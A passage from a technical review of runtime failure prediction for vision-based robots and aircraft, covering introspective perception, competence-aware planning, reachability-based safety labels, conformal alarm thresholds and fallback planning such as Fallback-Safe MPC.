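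The most common causes of error were glare and the dark edges at the bottom of walls. An autoencoder trained in the same buildings would probably rebuild those edges well, because they appear in many of its training images. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) found similar causes by grouping the recorded collisions of a camera-driven robot in simulated offices. The groups included thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and too-narrow gaps, none of which is unusual in an office.

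### From predicted errors to a route

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (CPIP; Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) uses predictions of the robot's own failures to choose routes. Its map consists of places joined by path segments, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. Catastrophic failures, such as collisions, end the task, while non-catastrophic ones, such as stopping for an obstacle that isn't there, require outside help.

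CPIP predicts failures in two stages. A network like IVOA's first picks out the image patches where the distance estimate is likely to be wrong. Two more networks then predict whether those errors will make the robot fail, one from all the patches in their original positions and the other from each patch separately. The system accepts a failure prediction only if both networks agree. Real failures are too rare to train a network on whole images without overfitting, so the first stage removes most of the irrelevant detail. When Rabiee and colleagues replaced both stages with a single network that predicted failure from the full image, that network did about as well as CPIP in the training environment but much worse in a new one.

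Each prediction updates the failure probability of the path segment:

l_t = log( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) + l_{t−1} − l_0.

Here p_t is the failure probability predicted from the latest images, l_t is the updated belief, written as the log odds of failure, and l_0 is its starting value. Suppose the robot starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a corridor. One prediction of 0.30 raises this probability to 0.30, and a second prediction of 0.30 raises it to 0.95, because each prediction is far above the starting value. The formula treats the two predictions as independent evidence, so if the same harmless reflection causes both, the robot will become much too sure that the corridor is dangerous.

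The planner uses this risk to compare the expected times of routes. If the corridor takes 30 seconds and a failure adds 300 seconds, the expected time is 33 seconds at a failure probability of 0.01 and 120 seconds at 0.30. At 0.30, a 60-second detour is the better choice.

Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that counts past failures on each path segment. They tested both on a wheeled robot in an indoor maze and across a whole floor of a building, and on a simulated car in city streets. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the number of failures each planner did not avoid, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

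| Setting | Tasks | Completed, CPIP | Completed, counting | Failures, CPIP | Failures, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Building floor | 20 | 100% | 80% | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Simulated streets | 100 | 97% | 83% | 3 of 78 | 17 of 78 |

Rabiee and colleagues report that CPIP cut failures by more than 80%, which matches the drop from 17 failures to 3 (82%) in simulation. It did this without long detours. Its average times were within 4% of those of a planner that knew the true failure probabilities, on tasks that both completed.

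The reduction is relative to a planner that has to fail at a place before it can avoid it. CPIP can avoid a shiny wall on its first visit, so one would expect it to have a large advantage in a new environment. The experiment didn't compare CPIP with an unfamiliarity score, so it doesn't show that CPIP would beat one.

In a separate test on the simulated streets, CPIP correctly predicted just over 70% of each type of failure. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from those in the training data. It could still avoid most failures on its routes, probably because a single warning can keep the robot off a segment on later trips.

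### Learning from a supervisor

Human supervisors can also provide the examples. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed a planner that learns how much help to request in each situation. It has four levels of autonomy, in which a person performs the action, approves it in advance, supervises it and can take over, or isn't involved. The robot uses past approvals, refusals and takeovers to estimate how people will respond, then chooses the level with the lowest expected cost.

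Suppose having a person guide the robot across a road costs 10 units. Supervising the crossing costs 2, plus 20 if the person takes over. If people take over in 30% of crossings, supervision costs 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 on average, so the robot should ask for supervision. If they take over in 50%, supervision costs 12 on average, so the robot should ask for guidance instead.

Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy given perfect knowledge of how people respond. This differs from the probability that a perception model is correct. A capable robot can have low competence in this sense if its supervisor doesn't trust it. The robot also needs permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid, so it doesn't learn through dangerous experiments.

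In a simulation, a delivery robot repeatedly crossed a campus with busy roads and closed doors. On its first trip, it asked for approval before 46% of its actions. After 150 trips, it performed 88% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. It needed about 275 responses to learn this for one fixed route and about 375 for routes across the whole campus.

The method breaks down when people respond to something that the robot's model leaves out. If a supervisor lets the robot open light doors but not heavy ones, and the robot ignores weight, the replies look random. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, the robot looks for situations where it can't predict the reply, searches its unused sensor data for something that correlates with the answers, and adds it to the model if it improves predictions on held-out replies. On the simulated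 campus, the robot learned to consider door size and the visibility at crossings, and chose the best level of autonomy in nearly every situation. Without these additions, it improved by only a few percentage points. But the robot can only add information that its sensors already provide, and the simulated supervisors were consistent apart from 5% random replies.

The 2023 dissertation *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* extends the model to several operators whose condition can change. This matters in practice because a tired supervisor may approve actions they would otherwise refuse.

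### Labelling images by what happens next

A wrong output from the perception model doesn't always lead to an accident, and a nearly right one sometimes does. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, therefore labelled images by their consequences. They studied a simulated light aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. From a camera on its right wing, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p, and its heading error, θ. The controller then sets the turn rate to

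u = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ).

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. Reachability analysis finds all the starting states (combinations of position and heading) from which this controller will take it that far within a fixed time. Each state gets the value

V = the smallest value of 10 − |distance from the centreline| over that time.

If the aircraft starts 4 metres from the centreline and drifts to 9 metres before it recovers, V is 1 and the state is safe. If it drifts to 10.5 metres, V is −0.5 and the state is unsafe, even though the aircraft was on the runway when the camera took the first image.

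Gupta and colleagues rendered the camera image for each of about a million states in a flight simulator and recorded how the controller would steer. They then calculated V backwards in time, working out each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) replaced the grid of states with a neural network that approximates V for different times of day and cloud conditions. The calculation took about 15 hours, and they estimate that simulating a million drives one by one would have taken about 70 days.

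Both studies labelled 240,000 images from three runways as safe or unsafe in this way, then trained an ordinary image classifier on them. The classifier needs only the camera image when the aircraft is moving. On the same runways at a new time of day and on two new runways, the 2023 version detected 90% to 97% of the unsafe images. The 2024 version detected an average of 98%, and 94% of its labels were correct. On the new runway at San Francisco, only about 83% of its labels were correct, and nearly all the errors were false alarms.

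The analysis also found a cause of failure that had little to do with odd-looking images. On one runway, the network mistook a clearly lit side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway in the morning. At night the marking was too dark to mislead it, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same position. Elsewhere on the runway, darkness hid the real centreline and caused a failure that didn't occur in the morning. A detector that flagged dark images would predict this second failure, but at the first position it would miss the morning failure and raise a false alarm at night.

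### Why prediction error is a poor label

A simpler method would label an image unsafe whenever the network's estimate is off by more than some threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues found states with large errors from which the aircraft still stayed on the runway, because the controller corrected its course as new images arrived, and states with small errors that built up until it left the runway. An error of 1 metre matters little when the aircraft is in the middle of the runway and pointing straight ahead, but can make it leave the runway when it is close to the edge and turning outwards. No single threshold suits both cases, so raising or lowering it didn't solve the problem.

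An ensemble of five networks had similar trouble. In some unsafe states all five gave the same wrong answer, and in some safe states their answers differed. A third method, which flags images unlike the network's training images, did better than both, but its results still differed from the reachability labels in many places. Chakraborty and colleagues mapped the states that each method marked as unsafe but gave no error rates, so it is unclear how much better the third method is.

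This challenges competency scores as well as unfamiliarity scores. Even a perfect estimate of the probability that the perception model is correct wouldn't show whether an error will take the aircraft off the runway. However, labels based on consequences apply only to the controller that produced them. If engineers change the steering formula or the speed, they have to repeat the analysis because some safe states become unsafe.

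### Slowing down and switching sensors

Both studies used the classifier to trigger a fallback that lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every image it flags. Normal control resumes when the classifier doesn't flag an image. The turn rate doesn't depend on speed, so a slower aircraft can correct its course in a shorter distance. The fallback reduced the share of unsafe starting states from 25.75% to 18.24% in the 2023 study and to 14.83% in the 2024 study, reductions of 29% and 42%.

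These are percentages of starting states, many of them close to the edge or pointing away from the centreline, not accident rates. Both studies report exactly 25.75% for the aircraft without a fallback, although they analysed different ranges of states over different times (8 and 10 seconds), so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 2023 to 2024 came from the better classifier.

Part of the benefit may also come from the time limit. The system processed 25 images per second, so even with constant alarms the aircraft would take 20 seconds to stop. After 10 seconds it would still be moving at 2.5 metres per second, and it might leave the runway later. Stronger braking would be an improvement.

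The other fallback, tested only in the 2024 study, replaces the camera's estimates with noisy position and heading readings like those from a satellite navigation receiver. It shrank the unsafe region considerably, though Chakraborty and colleagues give no figure. It is a good response to misleading markings, which don't affect satellite signals, but it requires a receiver accurate to about a metre.

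The classifier had trouble near the boundary between safe and unsafe states, where almost identical images can have opposite labels. It also did poorly on a test runway with yellow lines that confused the steering network. None of the training runways had yellow lines, so the classifier had no examples of that failure.

### Recovering without examples of failure

InFeR, which lets the robot Spot turn away from unfamiliar parts of a scene, can be trained without recorded failures. Wang and colleagues used 30 hours of successful drives. Unlike an autoencoder, InFeR learns its code for each image by predicting the driver's action, so the code should keep what matters for steering and discard much of the rest. In one test image, InFeR highlighted a closed door, while a similar detector trained without the actions highlighted the texture of the floor.

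Wang and colleagues tested recovery in four situations, with 20 trials each. They also tried a version that chose its recovery moves at random.

| Situation | Correct response | Handled by InFeR | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out cameras | Ask for help | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way out | Find the way out | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Back away and continue | 17 | 11 |

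InFeR detected 18 of the 20 moving obstacles and recovered from 17. The random version also detected 18 but recovered from only 11, so locating the problem improved recovery. However, Wang and colleagues chose situations missing from the training drives, so the trials test whether InFeR recognises unfamiliar trouble. They provide little evidence about failures in familiar scenes, such as the one involving the aircraft's misleading marking.

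### Detecting that a robot is lost

*MOON* (2026) applies failure prediction to robots that follow written directions through simulated buildings. Its detector learns from recorded runs in which the robot strayed more than 2 metres from the route and mostly stayed off it. When the detector raises an alarm, the system deletes the robot's stored images of the trip so far and switches to a policy trained to recover.

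Deleting the images helps after a mistake because the images tend to keep the robot going straight. In tests of four navigation systems, deletion raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% for robots that had just left the route, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% for robots still on the route. At those rates, deletion improves the overall success rate only if at least 65% of the alarms are correct. The complete system raised the success rate by 5.2 and 6.0 percentage points on two standard tests, while the same number of alarms at random times made the robot perform worse than it did with no alarms.

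General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, may reduce the need for recorded failures. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, without training them for the task, on classifying 34,912 frames from robot drives as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified the frames best overall, but InternVL often gave better early warnings. A model that recognises danger only as the robot reaches it can still classify frames well, so a test should also measure how much time the robot has left to react. The study used recordings, so no robot acted on the warnings.

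### Missed failures and false alarms

McAllister and colleagues' test on a remote-control car is still the most direct comparison of the two approaches. A collision predictor prevented far more crashes than a novelty score did. The predictor had been trained in a different building, so a change of surroundings doesn't necessarily make it fail. But the test covered only one small car and one kind of novelty score.

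Collecting enough failures is difficult because good robots rarely fail. *Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025) reports a failure predictor that was 98.9% accurate on flat ground but caught only 35% of failures, and most of its alarms were false. These figures imply that only about 1% of cases were failures, so a predictor that never raised an alarm would have been about 99% accurate. The weak predictor was still useful, since removing the failure risk from the planner reduced success by 2.5% in flat environments and 4.6% in more complex ones, though routes also took less time.

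A failure predictor for the lunar rover, trained on data from an empty lunar surface, would have no examples of astronauts or ladders. Engineers could add them to a simulator and record the collisions, but only for objects they think of in advance. An unfamiliarity score can flag an object nobody expected, but it can't flag a hazard that is familiar from the training data.

Using both methods would cover more of these cases, but it would also combine their false alarms, which is probably why adding a novelty score to the collision predictor didn't help McAllister and colleagues' car. A robot could reduce this problem by stopping or changing its route when it predicts a collision, but only slowing down when it detects only unfamiliarity.

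## What can be guaranteed about when the fallback starts?

With enough recorded faults, engineers can use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that misses at most a chosen share of new faults, such as 5%. This works with any alarm signal, but only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. Even a timely alarm is of little use if the vehicle can no longer reach a safe state when it sounds, so Fallback-Safe MPC combines a calibrated alarm with a planner that always keeps a safe state within reach. Perceive With Confidence instead uses conformal prediction to enlarge obstacles by a calibrated margin, and needs no alarm.

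### What a threshold of 0.8 leaves open

Suppose a robot makes ten decisions in a row, each correct with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten are correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Real errors are rarely independent, because a scene that causes a perception error now will probably still cause one a tenth of a second later. The probability would be 0.8 if the errors always occurred together, and 0 if they were spread out so that every sequence contained at least one. So if we know only that each decision is correct with probability 0.8, the probability that all ten are correct could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

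To guarantee that all ten decisions are correct with probability at least 0.95, however the errors are related, the ten error probabilities must add up to no more than 0.05. Split equally, this means each decision must be correct with probability at least 0.995. By the same argument, a 60-step path in the lunar planner requires about 0.9992 per step.

Pohland and Tomlin describe that planner as "probabilistically safe". In control engineering, such a claim normally concerns a whole run:

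P(the vehicle stays within its safety limits at every step) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk. The lunar planner only requires that the lowest regional score on a path is at least 0.8. Even if every score were a perfect probability, this would say little about the other 59 steps, or about the paths that the planner chooses later in the drive. The scores aren't perfect either, since PaRCE's calibration uses only familiar images. Pohland and Tomlin argue that a probabilistic score is easier to combine with other kinds of uncertainty when making decisions, but that is true only if the score behaves like a probability.

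In Pohland and Tomlin's summary table, the controllers with a regional map collided in 2% to 10% of runs, below the 20% one might expect from a threshold of 0.8. This is weak support for the claim because they published results for only one threshold. A better test would vary the threshold and check whether the collision rate changes with it.

### Setting a threshold from recorded faults

Conformal prediction uses recorded runs instead of a probability model. It assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this requirement.

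Suppose a monitor tracks a signal that tends to rise when perception fails, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction loss. Engineers record 99 runs that contain a fault and note the signal's peak in each run up to the fault. They set the alarm threshold at the fifth-lowest peak.

A new run with a fault adds a hundredth peak. If all 100 runs are exchangeable, the new peak is equally likely to have any rank. The monitor misses the fault only if the new peak lies below the fifth-lowest recorded one, which puts it among the lowest five of the 100. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 5%.

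For N recorded faults and a tolerated miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

k = α(N + 1), rounded down.

With 18 faults and a tolerance of 5%, k is zero, and the monitor can meet the guarantee only by sounding the alarm all the time. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% without a constant alarm takes at least 19 faults, and guaranteeing at most 1% takes at least 99.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the signal. If the signal were a random number between 0 and 1, drawn once per run, the threshold would be about 0.05. The monitor would catch 95% of faults but also raise false alarms in 95% of fault-free runs. Conformal prediction limits missed faults, but a good signal is still needed to keep false alarms rare.

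The 5% is also an average over all kinds of fault. If rain causes 90% of the faults and the monitor catches all of those, it can miss half of the remaining 10% and still meet the guarantee. The 5% is an average over possible sets of recordings too. With 99 faults, about one set in 20 produces a monitor that misses more than 9% of new faults. Engineers who have only one set can choose a stricter threshold in case theirs is one of these.

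The same procedure could replace the lunar planner's hand-picked threshold. Engineers could record the competency scores of 99 unfamiliar objects in the rover's way and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score. A new object of the same kind would then score above the threshold at most 5% of the time. But a new threshold would change the rover's routes, so the rover might approach objects from angles the recordings don't cover.

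### Keeping a safe state within reach

Landing is a natural fallback for a delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector, but it is unsafe over a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) therefore adjust the drone's normal flight so that it can always reach a safe landing place.

In model predictive control (MPC), a planner works out the best commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then plans again. Sinha and colleagues define a perception fault as an error in the camera-based estimate that exceeds a bound they set beforehand. They assume that some measurement, such as speed, stays accurate after a fault. A recovery set consists of states in which the vehicle can remain safe using only that measurement. For the drone, it could contain all landed positions away from the road.

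At each step the planner computes a normal plan towards the goal and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback plan must stay within the safety limits for every disturbance it allows for and every estimation error up to the bound. Both plans begin with the same command, so if the alarm sounds one step later, the vehicle has already carried out the first step of a safe fallback and can continue with the rest without another camera image.

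A simplified example shows how this restricts normal driving. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Its camera-based estimates can be off by 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. Braking takes 12.5 metres, over which a 7-degree heading error adds 1.5 metres of sideways drift. If the aircraft's estimated heading is straight down the runway, its estimated position must therefore be within 6 − 1.3 − 1.5 = 3.2 metres of the centreline. At half the speed, the drift falls to 0.4 metres and the limit rises to 4.3 metres. The planner can keep the aircraft closer to the centre or slow it down.

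In a simulated landing, a drone with an ordinary planner crashed when its camera failed, while one using Fallback-Safe MPC broke off the landing and flew away. In another simulation, the drone had to cross a road. With Fallback-Safe MPC, it stayed able to land on the near side, slowed down, and crossed once it could reach a landing place on the far side. With a planner that looked for a fallback only after the fault, it came down on the road. Both simulations used a perfect alarm, so they tested only the planning.

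### The alarm in the taxiing test

A run contains many images that resemble one another, so they do not count as independent examples. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by calibrating on a single moment per run, the first fault. An alarm at or before that moment is early enough, because the fallback plan is still valid. For M calibration runs with a fault, they prove that

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(M + 1) + shift.

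Engineers choose δ. The shift is the total variation distance between the distributions of conditions at the first fault in calibration and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With 33 faults and δ at 0.07, the bound is 10% if the shift is zero and 25% if it is 0.15. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the shift tightly without further assumptions.

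They tested the system on a simulated aircraft that estimated its position and heading with a network trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings. In a third of the runs, darkness, blur, image noise, rain or snow reduced visibility after 13 to 19 seconds. As in Richter and Roy's robot, the alarm signal was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images as the perception model. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which requires only a speed measurement.

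They calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance they tried, and the false alarm rate was close to zero even at a tolerance of 5%. With the tolerance at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The other stops were unnecessary but not necessarily false alarms, since an aircraft may survive a perception fault.

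These are strong results for such a small calibration set, but the conditions were favourable. Rain and darkness change the whole image, which makes them easy for an autoencoder to detect. The test runs also had the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a shift between the two.

Faults in familiar-looking scenes would be much harder to detect. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulations, a clearly lit side marking caused the steering network to err in good weather. If a tenth of the calibration faults had ordinary reconstruction errors like this, allowing only 5% of faults to be missed would lower the threshold into the range of normal images. The guarantee would still hold, but the aircraft would keep braking in normal conditions.

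The guarantee also applies to one run at a time. With a 5% miss rate, the monitor has up to a 40% chance of missing at least one fault over ten runs that each contain one. The system never returns to normal driving after an alarm, because the proof covers only the first fault.

### When there are too few faults

Collecting faults takes a lot of driving. If one drive in 1,000 contains a fault, recording 19 faults takes about 19,000 drives. Engineers can create faults on purpose, as Sinha and colleagues did with bad weather, but then the guarantee covers only real faults that resemble the artificial ones.

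Several recent monitors for learned robot controllers use successful runs instead. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the threshold limits the probability that a successful run triggers an alarm at any point. The simplest way to set such a threshold is from the peak signal of each successful run. With 99 such runs, raising an alarm only above the fifth-highest peak interrupts at most 5% of new successful runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that calibration must use whole runs because the steps within a run are correlated. A false alarm rate of 5% per step would interrupt 95% of runs with 60 independent steps.

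A single threshold can be too strict early in a task and too lax later, since the signal may rise even when the task is going well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies the threshold over time while keeping the limit on false alarms over the whole run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does much the same but omits the small correction for a finite number of runs, so it treats its error level as approximate.

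None of these thresholds limits misses. A monitor that never sounds an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero. Limiting interruptions may be the right priority for a factory robot that occasionally drops an object. For a vehicle, limiting interruptions guarantees availability, but safety still depends on how well the signal detects failures.

### Enlarging the obstacles

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction without an alarm. The robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, uses a depth camera and a network that draws boxes around furniture. The boxes are sometimes too small or in the wrong place, so the system enlarges all of them by a fixed margin before it plans a path.

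To find the margin, Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms with one to five chairs each. For each room, they computed the smallest margin that would make the boxes cover all visible chairs from every position in a fixed set. For a tolerance of 15%, basic conformal prediction would use about the 60th-largest of these 400 margins. They wanted the guarantee to hold with 99% confidence for the particular rooms they had simulated, which by the same mathematics requires about the 44th-largest. They used a margin of 0.73 metres on the real robot.

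A robot with larger boxes takes different routes, so it views the chairs from different places, and a margin calibrated on the old routes may be too small. Using the worst case solves this problem. Suppose the boxes in a room need margins of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 metres when viewed from four positions. If the old routes rarely pass the last position, calibrating on them gives a small margin, which fails when a new route goes there. A margin of 0.60 metres is enough for this room whatever route the planner chooses.

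Dixit and colleagues compared this worst-case version with one that averages over positions and had a margin of only 0.02 to 0.05 metres. When they changed how strongly the planner weighs the remaining distance to the goal in simulation, the averaging version's collision rate fell from 14% to 2%, but the share of runs in which it misclassified an obstacle as free space rose from 54% to 64%. The worst-case version had no collisions under either setting and misclassified obstacles in at most 2% of runs.

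Large margins could easily block the robot's way, so the system combines successive views and treats a place as free once any view has shown it to be free. This is sound because, in a room covered by the guarantee, the enlarged boxes are correct from every position. The planner must also avoid any state from which a collision is inevitable.

Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2025) extended the work under the same title and added trials at higher speed. The table gives the results on the real robot, where the guarantee allows collisions in up to 15% of rooms.

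| Trials | Rooms | Collisions, worst-case margin | Collisions, averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 | 20% | 67% |

The 20% collision rate is above the limit, but it comes from only three collisions. A robot with a true rate of exactly 15% would have three or more in about 40% of such tests. The slower trials don't confirm the guarantee either, because three collisions in 30 rooms are compatible with a true rate as high as 27%. Those trials do show that the worst-case margin is much safer than the averaged one.

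The guarantee may not apply to these trials. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs and the simulated ones had one to five, so the two sets aren't exchangeable. More chairs mean more chances for a box to be wrong. The robot still did fairly well, which suggests some tolerance for a moderate shift, although the theory does not guarantee it.

The margin also has a drawback: it leaves less than half a metre of free space in a passage 1.8 metres wide. When Mei and colleagues rotated the simulated chairs, boxes aligned with the walls fitted them so badly that the margin grew to 1.10 metres, and the robot often got stuck. Replacing the boxes with a network that maps occupied space in more detail raised the rate of reaching the goal by 40% or 46% (the paper gives both figures), still without collisions.

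The approach assumes that obstacles don't move, and it suits errors of limited size. If the network draws no box near an astronaut, a margin around the other boxes is unlikely to help. If such misses occurred in more than 15% of calibration rooms, the margin would have to grow to several metres and the robot could hardly move. A failed camera or sudden darkness calls for an alarm and a fallback like the one in Fallback-Safe MPC.

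### When people react to the robot

Unlike furniture, a pedestrian may react to a car, stopping or hurrying when it speeds up. The car plans around a safety zone calibrated on how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths, but a new plan changes how they walk and makes the calibration data out of date. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*.

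Their solution is to change the plan in small steps and add an allowance for the pedestrian's reaction each time. In simplified form,

next radius = measured radius + β × change in the car's commands,

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. Suppose the car starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres, and recordings show that 1.2 metres would have been enough. If β is 0.5 metres for each metre per second squared of acceleration, and the new plan changes the acceleration by at most 0.4, the next radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.4 metres. The car then collects new recordings and repeats the process.

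This requires an initial plan that is already safe and a known limit on how strongly people react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies a similar correction to controllers designed around mathematical conditions for safety and stability. Such limits are plausible for walking people but much harder to justify for a camera image, which can change completely when the sun comes out.

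Other methods reweight the calibration data to match the new conditions, but this requires estimating how the conditions have changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies this estimation as the main practical obstacle, particularly for high-dimensional data such as images.

Adaptive conformal prediction does not need the estimate, because it widens the margin after an error and narrows it after a success. It guarantees only the average error rate over time, so errors can still cluster when they are most dangerous. In the crowd experiments of *CoCoNav* (2026), its margin also repeatedly grew to infinity when conditions changed, which leaves a robot no safe path. Two methods that kept the margin bounded reached the goal in every trial.

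### Whether the fallback helps

Fallback-Safe MPC's guarantee depends on a recovery set that is safe in reality as well as in the model. In the taxiing test, the only constraint was that the aircraft stay within the edge of the runway. A stopped aircraft can satisfy that constraint and still block another aircraft that is landing.

The fallback must also work without the sensor that failed. Braking with a speed sensor meets this requirement, but the lunar rover's manoeuvre might not, because the rover uses a map from the distrusted camera to decide which way to turn, and it backs into an area outside the view of its forward-facing camera.

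*RESCUE* (2026) tested alarms and responses together on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into movements. The study restarted robots from saved moments in 1,562 runs and compared more than 128,000 continuations with and without various interventions. Whether a robot could still recover depended on which intervention was available. Some monitors that scored well on detection and timing did more harm than good once the study accounted for false alarms, the rarity of failures and the downsides of intervening.

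Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs would fail, and a monitor catches nine of them but also interrupts 5% of the other 990, or about 50 runs. If each rescue saves five minutes and each needless interruption wastes one, the monitor saves 45 minutes but wastes about 50. If a failure would instead wreck the vehicle, the same monitor is well worth using.
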